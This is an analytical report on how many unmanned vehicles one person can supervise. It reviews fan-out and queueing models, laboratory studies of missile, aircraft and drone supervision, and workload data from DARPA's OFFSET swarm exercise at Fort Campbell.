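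Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues. The researchers attributed a wait to lost awareness when an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing else. Typically, the person had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let one fly into a threat area. These waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

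With the waits included, predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was for management by exception, so people lost track of aircraft even when the software armed and fired the weapons. The display with suggestions caused particular trouble because people became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods it predicted, lost track of the current situation and then faced long queues.

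These percentages are changes in a calculated limit. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment didn't test whether people could handle the predicted number. Only three people used each display. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues did is probably more useful than the exact figures.

### The supervisor as a server in a queue

Fan-out formulas use average times, but vehicles request help at irregular intervals, so some requests may have to wait. Queueing theory estimates how long they wait by treating the requests as customers and the supervisor as the server.

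The simplest standard model is the M/M/1 queue. The first M means that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, *λ*. The second means that the time needed for each request also varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution, with many short interactions and a few long ones). The 1 means that there is one server, who can complete *μ* requests per unit of time when busy. The server is busy for a fraction *λ*/*μ* of the time, called the utilization, and the average wait before service is

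*W* = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))

Suppose each vehicle needs 10 seconds of attention every 120 seconds. The supervisor can complete 0.1 requests per second, and six vehicles produce 0.05 per second. The average wait is then 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 10 seconds. The same calculation for larger fleets gives:

| Vehicles | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 67% | 20 seconds |
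| 10 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 11 | 92% | 110 seconds |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

For the same vehicles, the basic formula gives 110/10 + 1 = 12, exactly the number at which the queue gets out of control. The practical limit is lower. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one on supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which performance fell significantly above about 70% utilization. Here that would limit one person to eight vehicles.

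The model also assumes that requests are independent, that the supervisor switches between vehicles instantly, and that the queue can grow without limit. It further assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many vehicles are already waiting. This makes a large difference in a small fleet, because a vehicle that has stopped to wait for help can't send another request. If each vehicle starts its next 110 seconds of neglect time only after it gets help, the standard formula for a closed fleet gives an average wait of about 15 seconds with ten vehicles, rather than 50 seconds, and only about 23 seconds with twelve. The longer waits in the table apply better when requests come from outside the fleet, such as new radar contacts, which keep arriving while the supervisor is busy.

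In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) of NASA applied the M/M/1 model to remotely piloted air taxis. They took the length of radio calls to air traffic control, about 14 seconds, from an earlier experiment with pilots, and simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size. The average wait rose from 6 seconds with four aircraft to 17 with eight and 56 with twelve. In one run with twelve aircraft, the simulated pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

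The model predicted 80% utilization with twelve aircraft, which sounds barely manageable, but pilots in the earlier experiment rated their workload with twelve near the top of the scale. One likely reason for the gap is that the model includes only the radio calls, not the time spent switching between them.

### Where the assumptions fail

*Vehicles depend on each other.* In a networked team, one aircraft's problem can produce requests from several others. Conversely, if one 15-second order redirects four drones, counting 15 seconds for each drone overstates the work. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) criticises older fan-out models because they only cover a person dealing with one machine at a time.

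Three US Navy researchers propose modelling supervisory control as a network of queues in *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering, 2014). In their simulated defence of an oil platform, only surface vessels can identify unknown contacts and only underwater vehicles can attack them. A contact therefore passes from one queue to the next, and a delay in identification also delays the attack. The article explains how to set up the model but doesn't use it to predict a fleet size.

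Requests for a supervisor's attention arrive in bursts. If ten vehicles lose GPS at the same moment and each needs 10 seconds of attention, the last one waits 90 seconds and the average wait is 45 seconds, even if the supervisor was idle beforehand. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimates that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long robots may wait. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) sets the number of remote operators for driverless taxis in proportion to the size of the batches, so that the chance of running short is one in a thousand. A military supervisor working alone has no spare operators to call on, and an enemy can cause bursts deliberately by jamming.

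A low average can also mislead. Saephan and Sadler compared runs with the same number of aircraft and found that the longest queues were often in the runs with the lowest utilization. In those runs, the calls came in dense clusters separated by long quiet periods.

*Neglect time depends on the mission and the enemy.* When Olsen and Wood reduced the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, the fan-out of their best robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1. Conditions in war can vary much more. Suppose a drone needs 15 seconds of help every ten minutes over empty country but every minute near air defences. The formula gives a fan-out of 41 over empty country and five near the defences. A commander who gives one person 20 drones because the approach was quiet will overload that person when the drones reach the target. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into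 a dynamic model that predicts workload, which suits missions like this better than a single number.

Fan-out depends on what level of performance someone chooses to accept. Suppose a drone drifts off its search line by one metre per second, and correcting it takes 15 seconds. If the commander tolerates an error of 50 metres, the neglect time is 50 seconds and the fan-out is about four. If the commander tolerates 200 metres, the fan-out is about 14, even though the drone and the supervisor are the same. A manufacturer can therefore advertise a higher fan-out by setting a lower standard, so a fan-out figure means little without the standard used to calculate it.

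Even a sensible standard for each vehicle doesn't ensure the best result for the mission. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes an eight-minute simulation in which twelve people sent robots into a maze to fetch objects before it exploded. Teams of six or eight robots fetched more objects than smaller teams but also lost more robots. With one point for each object and minus one for each lost robot, the best teams had between four and six robots. If robots were very cheap, a larger team might be better.

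### Crandall and Cummings's measures

Crandall and Cummings used the maze to test four ways of predicting fan-out. They took measurements with two, four, six and eight robots, and no method gave the correct answer from all four sets of measurements.

The basic formula's prediction rose almost in a straight line with the number of robots in the team, because neglect time also rose. People with two robots kept adjusting their routes, which cut the neglect periods short, while people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the supervisor is, so measurements from a small team can make a robot look less independent than it is. Cummings and Mitchell's version, which includes waiting times, gave fairly consistent predictions, but they were too low.

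Crandall and Cummings proposed measuring three things separately. *Interaction efficiency* covers how much a robot's performance improves while the person attends to it and how long that takes. *Neglect efficiency* covers how its performance changes when the person is not attending to it. *Attention allocation efficiency* covers how well the person divides their time, including how long they take to choose the next robot and how often they choose the right one. The fan-out formula omits this last measure, which got worse as robot teams grew.

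They then put these measures into a simulation that used the whole range of observed behaviour instead of averages. Its predictions followed the real trends in objects fetched and robots lost, but were less accurate for team sizes far from the one used to collect the data.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), ran a harder test with 64 people. They built the simulation from the results of 16 people who used a basic system, then used it to predict how the others would perform with new aids. One aid suggested answers to a visual search task, and the other let idle vehicles choose their own destinations unless the person objected within 15 seconds. Most of the predictions fell within the margin of error.

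The clearest failure involved two-vehicle teams whose vehicles could choose destinations. The simulation predicted that these teams would lose fewer vehicles than with the basic system, but they lost slightly more. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that people may have trusted the automation too much. A model built from people's behaviour with one system can't predict how a new system will change that behaviour.

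Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, include this kind of misjudgement in their model. The robots' abilities set an upper limit on fan-out, and people fall further below that limit the less accurately they estimate those abilities. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, as *Fan-Out Revisited* had predicted.

### Mixed fleets

The basic formula assumes identical vehicles but is easily extended to vehicles that differ. Each vehicle takes up a fraction *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the supervisor's time, and the fractions must add up to less than one. Three aircraft, each with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, take up 3 × 10/70, or 43%, of the supervisor's time.

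Nehme and Cummings simulated this fleet and three mixed ones. Replacing one aircraft with a surface vessel that needed help every 30 seconds made the supervisor busier and lowered performance. Replacing it instead with a radio relay aircraft that could go 120 seconds without help made the supervisor less busy, but improved performance only when the supervisor checked vehicles more often than necessary.

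A fleet with neglect times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds did worse than the uniform one. Nehme and Cummings attribute this to the time lost in switching between different kinds of vehicle, but a simpler part of the explanation is that the mixed fleet needs more of the supervisor's time. Its three vehicles take up 25%, 14% and 8% of that time, or 47% in total, even though their average neglect time is longer than that of the uniform fleet. The vehicle with the shortest neglect time accounts for more than half of the total, so the average understates how much attention the fleet needs.

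No people took part in these simulations. The researchers programmed the simulated supervisor to lose awareness as its utilization moved away from 50%, so the results show the consequences of that assumption but don't test it.

### Vehicles that can wait and vehicles that cannot

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the maximum team size is always at least the fan-out estimate. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, whose estimate falls when waiting times are included. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a vehicle can wait. If it can, an extra vehicle makes the queue longer but may still do useful work. The order in which the operator serves the vehicles then matters too. In the Carnegie Mellon simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster when a better scheduling rule replaced first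 come, first served.

If a vehicle cannot wait, the supervisor has to be free at the moment it needs help. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors of automated cars as a queue with no waiting space. This kind of model sets a much stricter limit on the number of vehicles than one that lets them wait. If each vehicle needs 10 seconds of attention every 120 seconds, a supervisor of two vehicles is already busy when about one request in twelve arrives, and a supervisor of six is busy for nearly one in three.

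In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot that runs into difficulty can either join the operator's queue or carry on alone and risk failure. Letting robots carry on alone shortens the queue, but each robot has to estimate its chance of succeeding without help.

The same aircraft can belong to both groups during one mission. It can wait while it circles far from the enemy, though it burns some fuel, but not when it has a few seconds to avoid a missile. The level of automation also matters, because under management by exception the time for a veto can run out while a request waits. In the M/M/1 example, if the supervisor takes requests in order and has 30 seconds to veto each one, the time runs out before the supervisor looks at about 11% of requests with six vehicles and about half with ten.

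## What do laboratory experiments show about the supervisor's limits?

Fan-out models calculate a limit from measurements of single vehicles or small teams. Experimenters can look for the limit directly by giving people more vehicles or a faster mission until their performance drops. These experiments also show what people do when they can no longer keep up.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

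Older Tomahawk cruise missiles flew a fixed course after launch. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk can accept a new target in flight, so someone has to watch the missiles and decide which to redirect. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain built a simulation of this job and tested it with 42 Navy personnel. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes its two screens. One had a map and a time bar showing each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table of the missiles that could still change target and a chat box.

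Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. A new target appeared every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two minutes at the fast one. At both tempos, performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Participants didn't have to steer the missiles, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of them and choosing between them. This experiment is also one source of the 70% limit on utilization.

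The evidence on situation awareness is less clear. Cummings measured it with questions in the chat box, such as how many missiles would hit their targets by a certain time. In her 2004 paper, she found no significant differences in awareness between workload levels and suggested that the questions might not be sensitive enough. But later accounts of the experiment report a significant drop in awareness at 16 missiles.

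For this task and these screens, performance starts to fall somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles. Cummings and colleagues point to a similar decline among air traffic controllers beyond 16 aircraft. In another experiment, however, four aircraft were enough to overwhelm some people, so 16 is not a general human limit.

### Four aircraft and a tempting schedule

Cummings and Mitchell used that experiment to measure waiting times. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes more fully how the 12 participants behaved. Nine were Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. The participants guided four aircraft to 19 targets in half an hour. At each target, the aircraft had to arrive on time, arm and fire within a 30-second window, and sometimes photograph the damage. Meanwhile, new threats appeared,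 orders cancelled some targets, and a commander asked questions by chat.

The timeline with suggestions caused more trouble than any other display. It highlighted periods in the next 15 minutes when several aircraft would need to arm, fire or take photographs at once, and dimmed everything else. It also recommended requesting a later deadline for one of the targets. Following this advice always removed that conflict but sometimes created another.

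The simulator approved each request with probability

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

where *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of approval, one made five minutes ahead had 49%, and one made a minute ahead had 12%. People knew only that early requests did better. Each answer took five seconds to arrive, and they couldn't make another request in the meantime.

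Many people kept asking for approval until the last moment. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to a tendency to overestimate small probabilities, but persistence may have been more sensible than it looks. If each request had an independent chance of approval, someone who asked every five seconds throughout the last minute had a 58% chance of at least one approval. The main drawback was that the other three aircraft went unsupervised for that minute.

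People with this display watched the timeline and neglected the map while they tried to improve the whole schedule. Some flew aircraft straight through air defences, or tried to fire while an aircraft was circling over the wrong target. In the harder session, they scored significantly lower than people whose aircraft fired under management by exception, but the display made no significant difference in the easier session.

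Users of the plain table never postponed a target to even out their future workload. They had to keep looking back and forth between the table and the mission clock on the other screen to compare times, and they scored about average.

With only three people per display, one weak participant could account for much of any difference between displays. Mitchell and colleagues also thought the poor result might be specific to their design, which did not show how uncertain its predictions were. In an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues, management by consent produced better results than either manual control or management by exception. The level of automation alone is probably a poor guide to how well a display will work.

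Overall scores can also hide serious errors. Participants destroyed eight targets that their orders had already cancelled, seven of them in the harder session. Management by exception produced the best scores, but its users made more of these errors than users of either of the other two timelines, although the numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. Still, a commander might not accept even one wrongly destroyed target in return for a higher average score.

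Overloaded participants reacted in one of two ways. One lost track of the right route for aircraft 2 and eventually left it circling for more than seven minutes. That aircraft missed its three remaining targets, but aircraft 1 and 4 stayed close to their plans. Another participant tried to keep all four aircraft going and did badly with every one, then did much better with the other three after giving up on aircraft 2. These two cases suggest that supervisors need a safe way to put a vehicle aside, but they don't show which strategy is better in general.

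Longer waits caused by lost situation awareness were associated with lower scores. The correlation was −0.89, compared with −0.59 for waits in queues. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

### Switching, interruptions and quiet periods

When a supervisor turns from aircraft 1 to aircraft 3, they have to remember what aircraft 3 was doing and find out what has changed. People are poor at noticing changes that happened while they were looking elsewhere. If catching up takes five seconds and helping the aircraft takes ten, the supervisor spends a third of their working time on switching. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) list slower and less accurate responses among the effects of switching. According to research that Cummings cites, performance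 suffers even when people only consider switching and decide against it.

Messages add task switches that the supervisor didn't choose. In the Tomahawk experiment, the researchers repeatedly told people that redirecting missiles came first and chat was the least important task. Many still answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent missile. Cummings labelled people "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Chattiness correlated with overall performance at −0.29, so it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

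Cummings describes this analysis as exploratory. The reported p-value of 0.008 is what a correlation of this size gives for about 82 sessions, roughly two per person. If the calculation treated those sessions as independent, the p-value overstates the evidence. The causation could also run the other way, since people struggling with the missiles may have turned to the easier task.

An interruption can also make someone forget a step. Cummings gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in 1987. Air traffic control contacted them in the middle of a checklist, and they never finished it. They tried to take off with the wrong flap setting and crashed, killing 154 passengers and crew.

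One remedy is to hold messages back until the person finishes a task. In office experiments by Mary Czerwinski and colleagues, this reduced the disruption, and messages related to the current task disrupted people less than unrelated ones. Delaying messages safely is harder on a military mission. In the four-aircraft experiment, orders to cancel a target arrived through the chat box, so software that held back one of these orders could have caused the error it was meant to prevent.

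Too little activity is also a problem, because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. A supervisor whose aircraft cruise for hours without trouble has a similar task, and may then have to make several decisions within a minute.

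The missile and aircraft simulations kept people busy, so they provide little evidence about vigilance. They do suggest that supervisors still have work to do under high automation. In the four-aircraft experiment, people under management by exception answered chat questions about as slowly as people who used the table and fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the people under management by exception had to work harder to follow a mission they weren't carrying out.

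Cummings and colleagues mention switching the automation off for a set period every hour as a way to maintain vigilance. This also gives the supervisor practice. With several aircraft, though, it would probably be safe only if the supervisor took over one at a time.

### When the swarm changes size

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles fixed, but on a real mission some fail and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 participants in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

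In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same. When it rose slightly, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. So 18 drones could feel like more work after 20 than after 16. These small changes hardly affected accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the effect on workload faded, but increases reduced accuracy and reductions improved it.

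Hunt and colleagues interpret the first result as "workload residue", meaning that effort from the larger swarm carries over. A simpler possibility is that participants repeated their previous rating out of habit. For example, someone might rate 18 drones as a 5 after giving 20 drones a 5, but as a 4 after giving 16 drones a 4. This would produce the same pattern without any lasting strain, and would also explain why accuracy stayed the same. Some participants did describe lingering disruption in their comments, which supports the researchers' interpretation. The paper reports averages and error bars but no significance tests.

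The suggestion is to add drones in small steps and remove them in large ones. This may help a supervisor monitor them, but the clips involved no decisions or commands. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring, and that a real supervisor would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

### Better displays

A good display can make a large difference when the task is simple and well defined. Porat and colleagues first asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five aircraft by comparing each aircraft's 13 readings, one by one, with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took about five minutes. The researchers then redesigned the form to mark faulty readings in orange or red, and tried further aids. From their studies, they concluded that an experienced operator with moderate automation could supervise up to 15 aircraft.

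In the same research, the limit was three aircraft when the operator also had to manage the missions and cameras. A claim that one person can "handle" 15 drones may therefore mean only that the person can notice when one breaks down. With more than three aircraft, teams generally did better than a single operator, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped.

Another approach is to use a sense other than sight. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a vest that vibrated in the direction of approaching hazards. Eighteen people each monitored a simulated car in some trials and a simulated drone in others, while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They used screens alone, the vest alone, and both together.

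Afterwards, people rated their own situation awareness. The score is the sum of their ratings of understanding and available attention, minus their ratings of how demanding the situation was.

| Information | Awareness score, car | Awareness score, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

The vest significantly raised awareness scores. Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but it was higher with the drone than with the car, partly because hazards could also come from above or below.

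People reported better awareness with the screens off, even though they had only a warning sound and up to three vibrations. How the score is calculated explains much of this. With the drone, the vest alone raised the score by 5.5 points, about 3.3 of which came from people rating the situation as less demanding. Someone with less information may well find a situation simpler without understanding it better.

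Participants also reported how many hazards approached, from where and in what order. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of those reports, so it shows that people felt more aware but not that they knew more. The vest never gave a false warning or missed a hazard, because the simulator had every vehicle's position. A vest used in the field would depend on imperfect sensors. Each person watched a single vehicle, so the study can't show whether someone could interpret vibrations for a dozen vehicles.

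*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for whole fleets. The supervisor wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones moving around its buildings. They can enlarge part of the city, or select a drone to fly by hand or reroute. A flat map and a status list provide an overview.

Six drone pilots, five of them licensed, used the system to inspect buildings in simulated seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the drones and the mission's progress. This tests what people know more directly than asking them to rate their own awareness. In the table, a higher awareness score means better answers, and the total number of points inspected is the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

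| Drones | Awareness of drone status | Awareness of mission progress | Workload (1–10) | Points inspected per drone | Total points inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. The limit for knowing which drones are in trouble appears lower, since almost all of the decline in that awareness in their data happened between five and ten drones. Awareness of the mission as a whole fell much less. With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped improving routes and waited for alerts.

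Larger fleets inspected more points in total, so a supervisor can lose track of individual drones while the mission still appears to go well. The number of points inspected per drone fell with a fleet of 15, but this is hard to interpret. That fleet covered about 90% of the 532 available points, so some drones may have run out of useful work.

The pilots liked the model city and used it as their main view. But the study didn't repeat the missions with an ordinary screen, so it can't show that the model itself improved the pilots' awareness.

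### Automation that adapts to the supervisor

In one common version of adaptive automation, the machine takes over more tasks when the supervisor is overloaded and gives them back when the load falls. Cummings and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload, though the difficulty is deciding when to switch.

The simplest trigger for changing the level of automation is an event. For example, software could raise the level as the aircraft approach their target, because cruising is usually easy and an attack is demanding. But designers have to choose these events in advance, so the method works poorly when something unexpected happens. It also gives everyone help at the same point, although some people need it much sooner than others.

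Software can also monitor the supervisor's performance, but by the time errors appear, it may be too late to help. Questionnaires have the same problem, because people normally fill them in after the task.

Researchers have therefore tried to infer workload from brain activity, heart rate or pupil size. One project, the Cognitive Cockpit, was designed to estimate a pilot's mental state continuously and change the level of automation to match. Cummings and colleagues warned in the mid-2000s that such readings were very noisy, varied widely between people and were not ready for operational use. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which adjusting the system to each person showed more potential than using settings based on group averages.

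Even a fairly accurate overload detector may trigger help at the wrong time more often than at the right time. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the overloaded minutes and the rest. It catches 45 of the overloaded minutes but also raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several high readings in a row, but then the help arrives later.

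Hunt and colleagues' results show that it is hard to decide when software should return work to the operator after a swarm shrinks. The operator's effort may stay high for a while, in which case software that only counts drones will return work too soon. But if operators are just repeating their previous ratings, software trained on those ratings will wait too long.

Frequent new plans can also interrupt the supervisor. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and others in which an automated planner offered new plans to someone supervising several kinds of vehicle. When the planner offered them very often, workload rose and overall performance fell.

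In the four-aircraft experiment, seven of the eight wrongly destroyed targets came in the busier session. Software that moved weapons from consent to exception whenever the supervisor was busy would remove the need for approval just when mistakes were most likely. It would be safer for the machine to take over routes and routine messages when the workload rises, and leave weapons approval unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues make the related suggestion of keeping high automation for routine work and using a different kind of support for critical events.

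### What simulators leave out

People may be bolder and less slowed by stress in a simulator, where mistakes don't kill anyone. One of the FleetScape pilots was comfortable with five drones, thought ten was "pushing it", and said "15 I only do in a simulator". Xu and colleagues also expect radio delays and poor camera pictures to make each real drone take up more of the supervisor's time.

The sessions were short. Hunt and colleagues' clips lasted seven seconds, the FleetScape missions seven minutes and the four-aircraft sessions half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues ran their simulation about four times faster than real time to fit a strike of several hours into that half-hour. They argue that the extra speed made up for the simplified task. It also removed most of the quiet time, so the researchers had no chance to see people become bored or tired.

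Participants usually have little practice. Those in the four-aircraft experiment trained for 90 to 120 minutes, and the researchers say that much more training could change the results considerably, particularly by reducing the time lost to poor situation awareness. Porat and colleagues' operators had four to seven years of experience with military drones. Their limit of 15 aircraft is higher than most, but they also had a simpler task, so it is unclear how much their experience helped.

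The enemy in these simulations follows a script. In the four-aircraft experiment, changes of plan came roughly every three minutes, whatever the participant was doing. A real opponent could send decoys to keep the supervisor busy, jam several aircraft at once, or wait until the end of a long shift to attack. A person could play the enemy instead, but each participant would then face a different mission, making their results harder to compare.

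## What happens when large groups of robots are supervised in the field?

In the field, supervisors also have to deal with wind, flat batteries, failing radios and people walking among the robots. Some of the most detailed data on how they cope come from DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which ran six exercises in military training towns. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the people commanding one of the swarms wore sensors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can.

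### The Fort Campbell swarm

The robots were small commercial drones and wheeled ground vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search a mock town for information, use it to find an important target, and secure that target. Simulated robots could join the real ones, and the commander directed both the same way.

Printed square codes represented the things the robots had to find, including civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and clues. Some codes also had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it. Some targets required several robots with the right equipment to act at the same time.

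The commander worked in a building with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander could turn, shrink or enlarge the model, and could point at a robot to see its equipment, battery level, current task and whether its data were up to date. The software displayed robots with the same task as one group, drew a ring around each known threat to show its reach, and hid less relevant finds.

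The team wrote a mission plan beforehand and refined it in a simulator, and the commander released it phase by phase. The commander could also call up a stored tactic, such as surveying a building, and adjust its settings. A central program called the dispatcher turned each tactic into instructions for individual robots. A building survey, for example, required drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. If the commander didn't name any robots, the dispatcher chose suitable ones nearby.

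Each robot then planned its own route. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so a drone flew home by itself when its battery ran low, and another could automatically take over its task.

Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the headset interface three to eight hours a week.

### How the researchers estimated workload

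Adams and colleagues divided workload into five parts: cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate the first four. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft.

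They produced an overall score every five seconds:

*W* = 100 × (*R* + *M*) / 70.4

Here *R* is the contribution of the parts they measured, *M* is the average contribution of the missing parts, and 70.4 is the highest overall value in the single-aircraft model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

This method can make the score too low or too high. Because *M* is a constant, the visual part of the score couldn't rise when the commander suddenly had more to watch. One commander thought visual demands contributed more to their workload than any other part. Stress, in contrast, made the score too high. One morning, the estimate of physical workload was 61 as the mission began, although the commander was hardly exerting themselves. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the lost readings with random values based on the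 good ones.

### How overload can be both frequent and rare

Adams and colleagues classed only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates of the commander's workload as overload, and none as underload, although they write in their abstract that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". They report the overload share as 3.2%, but 377 is 3.1% of all usable estimates and 3.2% of the 11,804 in the normal range.

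Both descriptions are accurate because the overload came in many short bursts. At five seconds per estimate, it totalled about 31 minutes in 17 hours, but it occurred in eight of the 12 shifts with data. The longest continuous period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The overall average also includes quiet periods, such as time spent waiting for the radio network to restart. In the busiest 35 minutes of the exercise that the paper analyses, 16% of the estimates indicated overload.

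The 3% figure is also sensitive to errors in the method. The scores averaged 46.6. Assuming they roughly follow a bell curve, the true share of overload would be about 12% if they were all five points too low and about 0.5% if they were all five points too high.

The table shows six of the shifts and the number of robots available to the team in each. Not all of the robots were active at once.

| Shift | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
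|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Mostly simulated at first (up to 125), then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, with 50 simulated added later, shared by two commanders | 0% (data for one commander) |

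Overload did not rise steadily with the number of robots. The share of estimates showing overload was highest when the commander directed 26 simulated robots from a hotel conference room because of rain. The comparison is rough, since the commander, the mission and the working sensors changed from shift to shift. One commander was overloaded in 4.8% of estimates and the other in 1.7%, but the first also had the two most difficult shifts at the training town.

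### What triggered the peaks

On 16 November, the team planned to launch all 91 real robots at once in front of DARPA's guests. Many robots got in each other's way near the launch area. Commanders normally waited for the robots to sort this out themselves, but with visitors watching, this commander stepped in early and issued orders to clear the blockages.

The highest score of the exercise, 70, came seven minutes into the mission, while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. A later spell of more than three and a half minutes came while the commander worked out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. In both cases, much of the commander's work was finding out what state the swarm was in. Lost situation awareness also caused most of the waiting time in Cummings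 and Mitchell's four-aircraft experiment.

The longest period of overload, on 17 November, occurred when no real robots were on a mission. The radio network kept failing, so the team restarted the software with 30 simulated robots, and the commander struggled to issue orders through a system that still wasn't working. Later in the shift, the team launched real drones in gusty wind. The display stopped updating, and some of the older drones began to fall. Colleagues kept asking the commander to order the rest home, but the commander couldn't do so until position data returned.

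Choosing robots by hand also added work, because the effort of giving an order grew with every robot. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher's choices. In an early shift with real and simulated robots, the dispatcher assigned both kinds to the same tactics. The commander then had to pick out only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew.

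Releasing a phase of the mission plan, by contrast, hardly changed the workload. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Adams explains that workload rose while a commander prepared a tactic and dropped once the order went out.

### How far the "yes" goes

The 100 robots in the paper's title include simulated ones. No shift with one commander and workload data used 100 real robots. On 16 November, the commander used 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different robots after the team added simulated ones, but these are totals over a period rather than the number working at once. On 17 November, more than 100 robots had tasks at once, but all of them were simulated and could not block each other. On 18 November, two commanders supervised the 140 real robots.

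Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a maximum of 250 vehicles at once for the whole project. The largest group Adams and colleagues list at Fort Campbell had 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated.

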